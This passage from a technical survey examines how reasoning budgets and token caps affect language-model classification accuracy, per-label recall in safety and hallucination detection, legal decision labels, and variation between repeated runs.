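| 1,024 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 75.1 | 86.0 |

A researcher who tested only with a 512-token limit would report that reasoning lowers accuracy by 21 points, but at 2,048 tokens it raises accuracy by 11. The effect varies by task. On true/false expressions, reasoning was ahead once the limit reached 1,024 tokens. On causal judgement, which asks how people would judge the cause of an event in a short story, it was still 3.7 points behind at 2,048, or about seven of 187 questions. Nie and colleagues suspect that truncation explains this gap too, but reasoning may not help with a question about other people's judgement. The share of unfinished answers on that task would help to decide between these explanations.

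They also conclude that reasoning hurts larger models more, because reasoning at 512 tokens lowered the 8B model's score by 36 points and the 27B model's by 77. But the difference may come from the models' generation rather than their size. The 8B model is a Qwen3 and the 27B model is a newer Qwen3.5, and the 9B Qwen3.5 model lost 78 points.

The usual remedy is to stop the reasoning at the limit and then ask for an answer. *ThinkBit* (2026) did this with compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems. One version scored 41.4% when it was forced to answer after 16,000 tokens, and 27.8% when it had 32,000 tokens and was not forced to answer. The lower score more likely reflects many unfinished runs than a collapse in accuracy at large budgets, though it would look like a collapse if both scores were plotted on one curve. Another compressed version fell from 36.6% at 4,000 tokens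 to 28.8% at 16,000 with a forced answer at both limits, so missing answers cannot explain every decline.

Nie and colleagues gave the unfinished reasoning to the same model with reasoning turned off and a separate token budget for the answer. On competition mathematics, this raised the accuracy of their two-stage system from 55.0% to 67.2% when the reasoning budget was 2,048 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, more runs finished on their own, and the gain was only 2.2 points.

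Unequal token limits can also distort comparisons between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports in its main results that two large open models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on a mathematics contest and scored 0%, so every response almost certainly hit a cap of 2,048. The small models that Zeng and colleagues trained could use up to 8,192 tokens, so these results cannot show that the small models reason better than the large ones.

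A tight token limit can also create an apparent turning point in the reasoning. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cut solutions off at various points and tested whether the model could finish from there. Ministral-3 seemed to have breakthroughs midway when it had 1,024 tokens to continue, but with 4,096 it could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the solution. The apparent breakthroughs were just the points where the remaining work fitted into 1,024 tokens. Gemma-4's early breakthroughs still appeared with the larger limit.

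### Correct answers lost at a larger cap

Individual answers can get worse even when the overall score does not. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four models on 2,017 questions from two mathematics sets and one science exam. Each model answered every question under seven token caps, from 64 to 4,096. The researchers then looked for questions that a model got right under one cap and wrong under a larger one.

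Between 3.6% and 25.8% of questions showed such a loss, depending on the model and the test. After Guedes de Souza and Panisson removed the truncated runs, the range was about 3% to 19%. For Qwen3-32B on arithmetic problems, the rate fell from 11.7% to 3.3%, so most of its losses came from truncated runs. For Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, it fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%. They also counted 1,193 pairs of finished runs in which the smaller cap gave the right answer and the larger cap a wrong one, which they call genuine overthinking.

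Their design does not support that conclusion. The cap was a software setting that the prompt did not mention, so the model could not react to it. All runs used temperature 0, so there was no random sampling. A run that finishes in 300 tokens under a cap of 512 should produce the same 300 tokens under a cap of 4,096. If the answer changes, something other than the cap caused the change.

Small numerical differences between computers are a likely cause. Guedes de Souza and Panisson sent their requests to commercial services. Llama-3-8B, which they ran on three services, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs, but Llama-3.3-70B accounts for 297 and ran on only one, so switching services is not the whole explanation. Nie and colleagues found similar changes with the cap unchanged. Between two runs of Qwen3-8B at temperature 0, 29 of 200 problems went from right to wrong or the reverse. 24 of them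 changed in the same direction, which suggests that something besides random rounding also differed between the runs.

Chance losses add up quickly over several caps. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in each of k finished runs, and the cap makes no difference. The question shows no loss only if all the wrong answers come before all the right ones, which has probability

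Σ (1 − p)^j · p^(k − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering a question correctly on each of four independent runs, there is about a 26% chance that a wrong answer will follow a correct one and be counted as a "loss". Random variation on a minority of questions could therefore produce all of the measured losses, which affected 3% to 19% of questions. It would also explain why only 6% to 14% of the affected questions were lost by more than one model.

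Overall scores hardly changed once the token cap was high enough for most runs to finish. When the cap rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic went from 68.7% to 67.0%, within its margin of error, and Llama-3.3-70B's went from 76.3% to 77.6%. To show that a larger cap makes correct answers wrong, a study would need to test each cap twice and find that more answers go from correct to wrong between caps than between two runs at the same cap.

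The changes in ranking are better supported, because they show which model finishes within the token limit. Llama-3.3-70B led on arithmetic at 256 tokens, with 62.4% against 48.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-OSS-20B led at 4,096. On competition mathematics at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B came first over all questions, while Qwen3-32B came first on the questions that all four models finished. A user with a strict token limit needs the ranking over all questions, but that ranking doesn't show which model reasons better.

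### Pushing a model past its stopping point

Forced continuation makes a model keep writing after it would have stopped, so the curve includes lengths the model would never reach in ordinary use.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) shows that the extra text can lower accuracy. A small version of DeepSeek R1 did worse on competition mathematics the more often the software restarted it. In one example, the model reached the same correct answer after two restarts. After the next one, it reopened steps it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

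The damage varies between models. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forced continuation barely changed the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but could lower that of a 70-billion-parameter one. The timing of a "Wait" may matter too. Zeng and colleagues examined four that a model itself wrote in one piece of reasoning. The two near the start led to useful corrections, while a late one used 700 tokens on a step the model had already confirmed. An inserted "Wait" always comes after the model has tried to stop, so it may act more like the late ones, though one example is weak evidence.

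Some declines at a set reasoning length occur even though the model was not forced to continue after it tried to stop. In the function-calling experiment, the two Qwen models always reached the token cap on their own, so, as Qi points out, forced continuation could not have caused the collapse. But the prompt also told the model how many tokens it could use, so the instructions changed with the cap.

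The objection to forced continuation applies fully to the declines in mathematics that researchers measured by inserting "Wait", but not to the results on German employment clauses, where Wardas raised only the effort level. Accuracy curves from forced continuation would be easier to interpret if they also showed where the model would have stopped and its accuracy at that point.

### Hard questions take longer

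Studies often find that wrong answers come with longer reasoning. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of made-up legal cases. One task was a form of classification, with two yes/no labels for whether a lawyer could emphasise a given difference between the cases and whether the opponent could play it down. Across the tasks, models consistently used more tokens when they answered wrongly.

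This pattern would appear even if longer reasoning always helped. Suppose a model labels 80 easy messages with 200 tokens each and gets 95% right. It spends 2,000 tokens on each of 20 hard messages and gets 60% right, but would have gotten 40% right with direct answers. The long answers are much less accurate than the short ones, even though reasoning raised accuracy on the hard messages by 20 points.

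There is good evidence that harder problems lead to longer reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that wrong answers had longer reasoning than correct ones on three mathematics sets, and that reasoning length rose with the problem's difficulty grade. In a counting test, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a median of about 2,100 tokens for correct answers, 2,700 for wrong ones and 6,400 for runs that gave no number, nearly all of which ended at the token cap. The paper notes that a hard item can both use more tokens and fail.

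For five of the ten models Jiang and colleagues tested, attempts still running past a certain length were more likely to finish wrong than right. Even so, the total number of right answers kept growing as the cap on length rose, so cutting off long runs would be the wrong response.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) controlled for question difficulty by comparing several answers to the same question, as Gema and colleagues had done. It found that answer length made little difference to accuracy on easy questions or the hardest ones. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and lower for much shorter or longer answers.

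Part of that peak may come from how the paper measures an answer's length, in standard deviations from the average length of correct answers to the same question. If a question has only four correct answers, none of them can be two standard deviations from that average, so any answer that far from it must be wrong. An early mistake may also have made some answers long, as with Gema and colleagues' ranked answers.

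### Comparing runs at the same length

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used a stricter test in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, comparing effort levels at matched lengths on two multiple-choice exams. If a low-effort run stopped after 400 tokens, they cut the high-effort run at 400 and took the option the model then gave the highest probability.

At that point, low or medium effort was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. This lead doesn't show that high effort makes the reasoning worse, because the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared all runs at a fixed 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which run had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and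 none of the differences within those pairs was clearly above or below zero. Lower effort was ahead mainly because it had stopped sooner, and high effort could overtake it when allowed to finish.

The same method can detect a real improvement in the reasoning. Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritize an early answer raised its accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on one exam. Where neither run finished, the gain was still 2.7 points, so earlier stopping was not the only cause. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain shrank to one point and was uncertain.

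Carlon and colleagues also drew a budget curve that avoids both truncation and forced continuation. At each token budget, they used a run's final answer if it had finished, and otherwise the option it favoured at that point. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the same exam rose from 50.4% without reasoning to 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, almost the 76.8% it reached with no cut-off. Some smaller models lost a little accuracy at the longest lengths, but there was no general decline. Among only the runs still going at each point, accuracy levelled off or dipped, because runs on the easier questions had already finished.

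The test can still affect the result when lengths are matched. Reading an answer from unfinished reasoning may change that answer, although the results held when the model wrote its answer out instead. Comparing only pairs in which both runs are unfinished also selects harder questions. The evidence covers two model families on exam questions, and nobody has yet applied the method to tasks with labels such as sentiment or contract validity.

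The table sets out what a budget curve can show under each method.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap, with unfinished answers scored as wrong | How many correct answers arrive within the limit | Whether longer reasoning makes answers worse |
| Cutting the reasoning off, then demanding an answer | Which answer the model favours at that point | How it would answer if it had stopped by itself |
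| Effort level | The effect of a setting that users can choose | The effect of length alone |
| Forced continuation | Whether an answer survives further reasoning | What happens in ordinary use |
| Sorting ordinary runs by length | Which questions and runs take longest | Whether the length caused the errors |
| Pairing runs of one question at the same length | Whether a setting improves the reasoning or only ends it sooner | Which setting is more accurate once both runs finish |

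## What does reasoning do to individual classes and to false alarms?

Overall accuracy can stay the same while a model gets worse on the label that matters most. In this invented test, the same model labels 1,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, at each of two reasoning budgets.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages caught (TP) | 70 | 50 |
| Unsafe messages missed (FN) | 30 | 50 |
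| Safe messages wrongly flagged (FP) | 30 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| F1 on "unsafe" | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Accuracy rises slightly because the model makes 22 fewer false alarms and only 20 more misses. But it now misses half of the unsafe messages. A service that suspends users automatically might accept that in return for fewer false alarms, while one that sends every flag to a human reviewer probably would not.

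*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a real test, in which the small open model Llama-3-8B labeled messages as safe or unsafe. When it answered directly, the model flagged 1,095 safe messages as unsafe. Reasoning corrected 705 of those mistakes and added 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. Yet the model's average accuracy over nine safety test sets fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. If both results cover the same messages, reasoning made the model miss more than 642 additional unsafe messages.

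The model may have become less likely to flag any message without becoming worse at telling safe from unsafe. A fairer comparison would set both versions to the same false alarm rate and count how many unsafe messages each one catches.

### Reading confidence from the label

That comparison needs a score for each message as well as a label. Chegini and colleagues had the software write the start of the model's answer, up to the point where the label belongs, and read the probabilities of the two possible next words. With reasoning on, they did this after the model had finished its reasoning. The score is

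s = p("Unsafe") / (p("Unsafe") + p("Safe")).

Normally, the classifier flags a message if s is above 0.5. To limit false alarms to 1%, the researchers raised the threshold until no more than 1% of the safe messages scored above it. They then measured recall at that threshold.

The study covered safety detection, on either users' prompts or models' responses, and hallucination detection, in which the model checks whether a supplied document supports an answer. Some of the models had no special training for these tasks, and others were trained further (fine-tuned) on one of them. The researchers prompted ordinary models to reason and turned reasoning off in reasoning models by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go.

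The table gives average results in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it. Lynx is a family of Llama models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), safety | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 63.4 → 54.9 |
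| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| Lynx-70B, hallucinations | 76.4 → 86.5 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 69.1 → 68.5 |

In the full results, which cover 19 model-task pairs, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 pairs but lowered average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate in all 19. The losses in recall ranged from about 1 to 26 points.

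The fine-tuned safety classifier lost the most, catching 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier wrongly flags 99 safe messages with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it also catches 40 unsafe messages, so 29% of its flags are correct. With reasoning, it catches about 14, and 12% of its flags are correct.

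Chegini and colleagues changed their paper's title from "can hurt recall" to "hurts recall" in the version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The firmer wording fits the average results, but not every test set. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of sound answers at the normal threshold, so reaching 1% took only a small threshold adjustment.

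Reasoning also did better when more false alarms were allowed. At a limit of 15%, it raised QwQ-32B's recall on hallucinations from 77.4% to 84.8%. On safety, the ordinary models without fine-tuning gained nothing from reasoning even at that limit.

Some of the accuracy gains on safety probably come from making up for a badly placed threshold. AUROC, a common measure of how well scores sort items, is the chance that a random unsafe message scores higher than a random safe one. On one of the safety sets, OpenAI's moderation data, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. The model's scores sorted the messages better without reasoning, but the threshold of 0.5 flagged too many of them. A developer could probably have gained much of that accuracy without reasoning by raising the threshold.

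### How mistakes become certain

Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the score to see where the confidence comes from. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. The average probability across all the false alarms rose steadily towards certainty in every setting they plotted.

Those averages exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because the researchers selected messages that the model ended up flagging, so any score that started low had to rise. The scores for all messages are better evidence. With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety model scored most messages below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

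Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing them all towards 0 or 1 without changing their order would not affect it. Recall falls when safe messages move above unsafe ones at the top of the ranking.

Suppose a test has 1,000 safe messages and a 1% limit on false alarms, which allows ten. Reasoning leads the model to score 30 of the safe messages at 0.999. To exclude them, the threshold must be at least 0.999, so the classifier misses every unsafe message that scored 0.999 or lower. If the model had scored those 30 safe messages at 0.6 or 0.7 instead, a threshold of 0.8 would have excluded them while still catching the unsafe messages that scored above 0.8.

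The randomness of reasoning is a likely explanation for the overtaking. If 30% of possible reasoning runs on a borderline message would end in "unsafe", a single run will score it near either 0.99 or 0.01, whereas a direct score of about 0.3 would have reflected the uncertainty. If this is right, averaging the scores from several separate runs should recover some of that uncertainty.

### Combining the two scores

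Chegini and colleagues tried a simpler combination, the plain average of the scores with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate to 79.2%, higher than either score alone. Across the hallucination sets, the average kept most of the accuracy from reasoning and most of the recall from direct answers.

The combined score worked less consistently on safety. For Qwen2.5-32B, it had the best accuracy (82.2%), but its recall at the strict limit was 33.0%, below the 36.1% from direct answers alone. The method takes slightly more computation than reasoning alone because the model must also give a direct answer.

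Changing the prompt also helped. With reasoning enabled, QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% when the researchers told it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. Direct answers still did better overall.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked poorly. With false alarms limited to 1% on the safety sets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, while the label probabilities from the same prompts gave 30.6% and 16.8%. On several sets, stated confidence gave zero recall. Models tend to repeat a few numbers, and if 3% of safe messages get the top number, no threshold can flag just 1% of them. Developers who cannot see a model's token probabilities therefore have little control over false alarms.

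The study covers only open models of up to 70 billion parameters and two yes/no tasks. It compares results only with reasoning on or off, so it cannot show whether a larger reasoning budget makes the loss worse. The token-by-token scores suggest that a short chain might cause a smaller loss than a long one, but confirming this would require testing several budgets. On a small test set, the 1% limit depends on very few messages; with 400 safe messages, the four highest-scoring ones set the threshold.

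### Four decisions by a prosecutor

Few studies publish scores for each label at several reasoning budgets. Most report only overall figures, such as the accuracy and macro-F1 in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues. The most detailed exception is a study in criminal law.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, asked models to predict what Chinese prosecutors decided after reviewing a case. There are four possible decisions:

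- prosecute
- drop the case for insufficient evidence
- drop it on statutory grounds, because the conduct is not a crime or the law rules out liability
- drop it at the prosecutor's discretion, because the suspect is guilty but does not need to be punished

The budget experiment used 100 cases, 25 for each decision, and ran every case eight times at each budget. The table shows GPT-5.4's average F1 for each decision.

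| Effort | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary | Prosecute | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| low | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| medium | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| high | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| extra-high | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Macro-F1 rose by five points between no reasoning and medium effort, but only two of the four labels improved. The statutory label gained 24 points, while the discretionary label lost eight and prosecution lost six. The discretionary loss is over four times its standard error across runs, but that error doesn't include the variation from which 25 cases were in the test.

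The collapse at extra-high effort looks more like missing answers than bad judgement, although Lu and colleagues do not explain it. They also scored the same answers on the simpler question of whether the prosecutor would prosecute at all. Between high and extra-high effort, the overall score fell by 34% on both this question and the four-way one. If the model had started to confuse the three reasons for dropping a case, the score on the simpler question would have fallen less. One would expect equal falls if about a third of the answers were missing and the rest were as good as before.

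The other four models show that the discretionary loss does not occur in every model. This table gives the change in F1, in points, from each model's lowest reasoning budget to its highest, except for GPT-5.4, where the comparison stops at high effort.

| Model and budgets | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary | Prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none to high | +9.6 | +20.9 | −7.1 | −4.4 |
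| Claude Opus 4.6, cap of 0 to 4,096 tokens | +3.5 | +16.5 | +4.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Max, cap of 0 to 4,096 tokens | +11.0 | +22.3 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none to extra-high | −5.1 | +7.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low to high | −0.8 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

Only the statutory label improved for every model with more reasoning. Gemini's gain was small, but it had no setting without reasoning and already scored 0.84 at low effort. Statutory cases often depend on finding the right rule. In one, a village official had invented compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. That amount is above the criminal threshold for a state official (30,000 yuan) but below the one for a company employee (60,000 yuan), and the prosecutors applied the company rule. Gemini got this case wrong, but a model can settle this kind of question by working through the statutes.

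Discretionary cases depend more on how prosecutors weigh the facts. One suspect had caused a fatal traffic accident, surrendered, compensated the victim's family and received their forgiveness. Gemini recognised the surrender as a reason for leniency but still recommended prosecution. Examples helped here, as they did in the codebook study. Adding one solved case per decision to the prompt raised discretionary F1 by 6.5 to 12.1 points for four of the five models, but not for GPT-5.4.

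The best reasoning budget also differed by label within one model, so no single setting was best for every label. Qwen3.6-Max did best on discretionary cases with a 512-token cap (0.60) and on the other two reasons for dropping a case with a 4,096-token cap.

These scores would be lower in practice because most of the decisions that prosecutors publish are prosecutions. On the full collection of 4,630 cases, GPT-5.4's default setting, which uses no reasoning, scored 0.30 on statutory cases and 0.32 on discretionary ones, compared with 0.56 and 0.46 on the balanced sample. When a label is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. A reasoning budget that makes a model slightly more likely to choose a rare label could therefore add many false alarms on live cases, even if it seemed harmless on balanced data.

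### When both answers improve

More reasoning does not always improve accuracy on one label at the expense of another. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) asked models to judge whether a reviewer had correctly found a mistake in a draft. In one case, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and the draft proposes raising the dose to 25 mg and returning to the "previous dose" if there are side effects. The patient's record has a field labelled "Previous Dose" that lists an older dose of 15 mg. The right dose to return to is 20 mg, but a reviewer who matches the draft's wording to the field label will say it is 15 mg.

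The reviewer was right in 20 of the 30 items, so a model that always agreed would be 67% accurate. Ekekezie therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct criticisms accepted and the share of mistaken ones rejected. A model that always agreed would score 0.5 on this measure. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at extra-high effort.

Both shares must have improved, because an average of 0.156 means that neither was above 0.312, and an average of 0.942 means that neither was below 0.884. A score as far below chance as 0.156 suggests that the model was consistently following the misleading field label, a mistake that reasoning could correct from facts in the prompt. The evidence is narrow, because all 30 items are variations on ten invented cases about the same word.

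### Neutral labels and neighbouring grades

Reasoning can lead a model to label fewer items neutral. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, had models classify 4,845 sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The prompts varied whether and how much the models reasoned, but set no token budget. The table shows how GPT-4.1 classified the neutral sentences, which made up 59.3% of the total. All figures are percentages of the whole dataset.

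| Label given to neutral sentences | Direct answer | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (correct) | 41.0 | 30.4 |
| Positive | 14.4 | 21.1 |
| Negative | 4.0 | 7.8 |

Recall on neutral sentences thus fell from 69% to 51%. The model caught 90% of the truly positive sentences instead of 85%, but its F1 on "positive" fell from 0.72 to 0.67 because it also labeled so many neutral sentences positive. GPT-4o's correct neutral answers fell much less, from 42.9% to 40.5%.

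One neutral sentence only describes a property company that buys, owns and runs offices in four American cities. The reasoning model o3-mini took this as a sign of expansion and labelled it positive. The human annotators also found it hard to tell positive from neutral sentences, agreeing only 75.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% for positive and negative.

The wording of the prompts probably contributed to the shift. Vamvourellis and Mehta asked the models whether the news was good or bad for the share price and offered "unknown" as the third answer, which they counted as neutral. Once a model has produced an argument for a price rise, "unknown" no longer fits, even if the sentence is neutral. GPT-4.1 also labelled more of the neutral sentences positive when it had to give the label before an explanation, so reasoning was not the only cause.

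A label such as "cannot tell" may have the same problem. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested seven models with five lengths of reasoning on questions that have no settled answer, such as forecasts of one-off events and open-ended dilemmas. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), but caused no such drop on control questions with definite answers. The drop was clear in the medium-sized and large open models, weaker in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. A classifier with an "undecidable" label has to make a similar judgement, although these questions are not standard classification items.

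The evidence on neighbouring grades of a scale is even weaker. GPT-5.2 put far fewer heart-surgery patients in class IV when it reasoned, but one small test cannot show whether reasoning generally lowers grades. A developer can check for such a shift on unlabelled data by counting how often the model gives each grade at each reasoning budget.

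## How much do repeated runs differ, and how many are needed?

A model's labels change between runs at the same reasoning budget, so the number of times it gives each grade can differ between two budgets even if the budget has no effect. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent Claude Opus 5.5 the same request five times in one day. The model had to judge from public documents whether a study of a blood glucose meter had included at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. One run answered "satisfied", one answered "not satisfied" and three answered "cannot determine".

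### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from the random sampling of the reasoning, where one unusual token early on can change everything after it. If a model gives label k with probability pₖ, two runs disagree with probability

1 − Σ pₖ², summed over the labels.

With two labels, two runs disagree 2% of the time when the model favours one label 99% of the time, 18% at 90% and 48% at 60%. Answers should therefore change mostly on borderline items, and they do. In a small example from the security study *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), 11 of 200 classifications changed on a rerun and 18 changed when the prompt was reworded, with seven items in both groups. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev returned a probability with each yes/no verdict. Over five passes, it changed its verdict only on items where that probability averaged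 between 0.4 and 0.6.

Models tend to change their labels between runs more often on texts that human annotators disagree about. Over ten runs in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 40.6% of the texts that annotators disagreed about and 11.2% of the others. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 6.0% and 1.0%. A model can give the same label in every run to a text that people find ambiguous, but this consistency doesn't make the label correct.

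At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but repeated runs can still differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions inside the network. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

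Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed this with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. According to the newsletter The Signal, they turned the randomness off, asked it 1,000 times for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

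A rounding difference is unlikely to change a short, direct answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, add that results can also vary because companies update models without announcing it, and because some models route each token through only a few of their many subnetworks and may not choose the same ones each time.

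Many developers can no longer set the temperature to zero. Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services. Eight of these 14 deployments rejected the setting. The four Google deployments accepted it, but Google's documentation says they ignore it. Temperature zero made little difference in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, where it was available. Over five runs, a GPT model changed its answer on 15.5% of 400 cases at temperature 0 and 16.5% at 0.1.

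Researchers who run a model themselves can remove the variation between runs by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. Suzuki did this with Gemma 4 31B, and repeated runs of each of 70 prompts gave byte-identical outputs, 350 in all, but took 18% longer. Without the fix, the output varied on 58 of the prompts and the label on five. Suzuki's company built the pipeline that uses this method, but the comparison changed only one setting on one server.

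Forcing a model to give identical outputs on every run does not make its labels more reliable. A borderline item will get the same label each time, but a small change to the prompt might reverse it. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) kept some randomness because agreement between runs that cannot differ does not show how uncertain the model is.

### How many labels change?

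How much repeated runs differ depends heavily on how many runs the researchers made. Çelebi and Penczynski write that 8–12% of labels change over 30 to 50 repeats, but give a range of 2–12% elsewhere in the same article. They cite two studies that found a much wider range.

*Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) reports 50 runs of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo at temperature zero on financial texts. Neither model generates reasoning before its answer. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence in a company report is about the future, labelling the sentiment of news, and rating sentences from US central bank statements on a five-point scale from "dovish" to "hawkish". The table gives percentages of items, first for GPT-4o-mini and then for GPT-3.5-turbo.

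| Task | Two runs give different labels | Label changes at least once in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking or not (2 labels) | 1.0 / 1.9 | 3.8 / 7.8 |
| News sentiment (3) | 2.3 / 3.6 | 11.7 / 18.9 |
| Central bank statements (5) | 11.1 / 7.0 | 44.3 / 34.7 |

A few of these figures are close to 8–12%, but the share on the five-point scale is about four times as high. One column also gives the share of items whose label ever changes, while the other gives the share on which two runs differ. The share that ever changes rises with the number of runs. If a model gives its usual label 90% of the time, the chance that at least one run gives a different label is 27% in three runs, 41% in five and over 99% in 50. Only the share on which two runs differ can be compared between studies with different numbers of runs.

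*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models in ten runs at temperature zero on eight multiple-choice tasks, including logic and college mathematics. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions. Mixtral-8x7B did so on only 7% of the mathematics questions.

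Newer models still vary widely in how often their labels change between runs. In Suzuki's test, the number of prompts whose label changed within five runs on one day ranged from 0 to 18 out of 70. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each of two days, but one or two labels, depending on the service, differed between the days, which repeats on a single day would have missed.

Stability can also differ between models that perform about equally well. In the student screening study, the GPT model's answer varied across ten runs on 23.6% of the 2,258 cases, and Gemini's varied on 1.5%. When each model's most common answer for each case was scored, the GPT model's macro-F1 was 0.734 and Gemini's was 0.739.

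### Diagnosis codes

In the best-known comparison of stability with and without reasoning, researchers tested four reasoning models and four ordinary ones on ICD-10 codes, the standard codes hospitals use for diagnoses. They used 3,000 hospital discharge summaries, with 150 that had the code and 150 that didn't for each of ten common codes. Software first turned each summary into a list of standard medical terms, marked as present or negated. The models then answered yes or no to whether the summary contained the diagnosis.

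Each model ran three times at its default temperature, and the majority answer counted. The reasoning models averaged 71% accuracy and the ordinary ones 68%. Average F1, calculated from the results for each model, was 66% for the reasoning models and 59% for the ordinary ones, though the article's abstract gives 67% and 60%. But the reasoning models gave the same answer in all three runs on only 84% of summaries, compared with 91% for the ordinary models. When three yes/no answers are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs differed on average on about 11% of summaries for the reasoning models and 6% for the ordinary ones.

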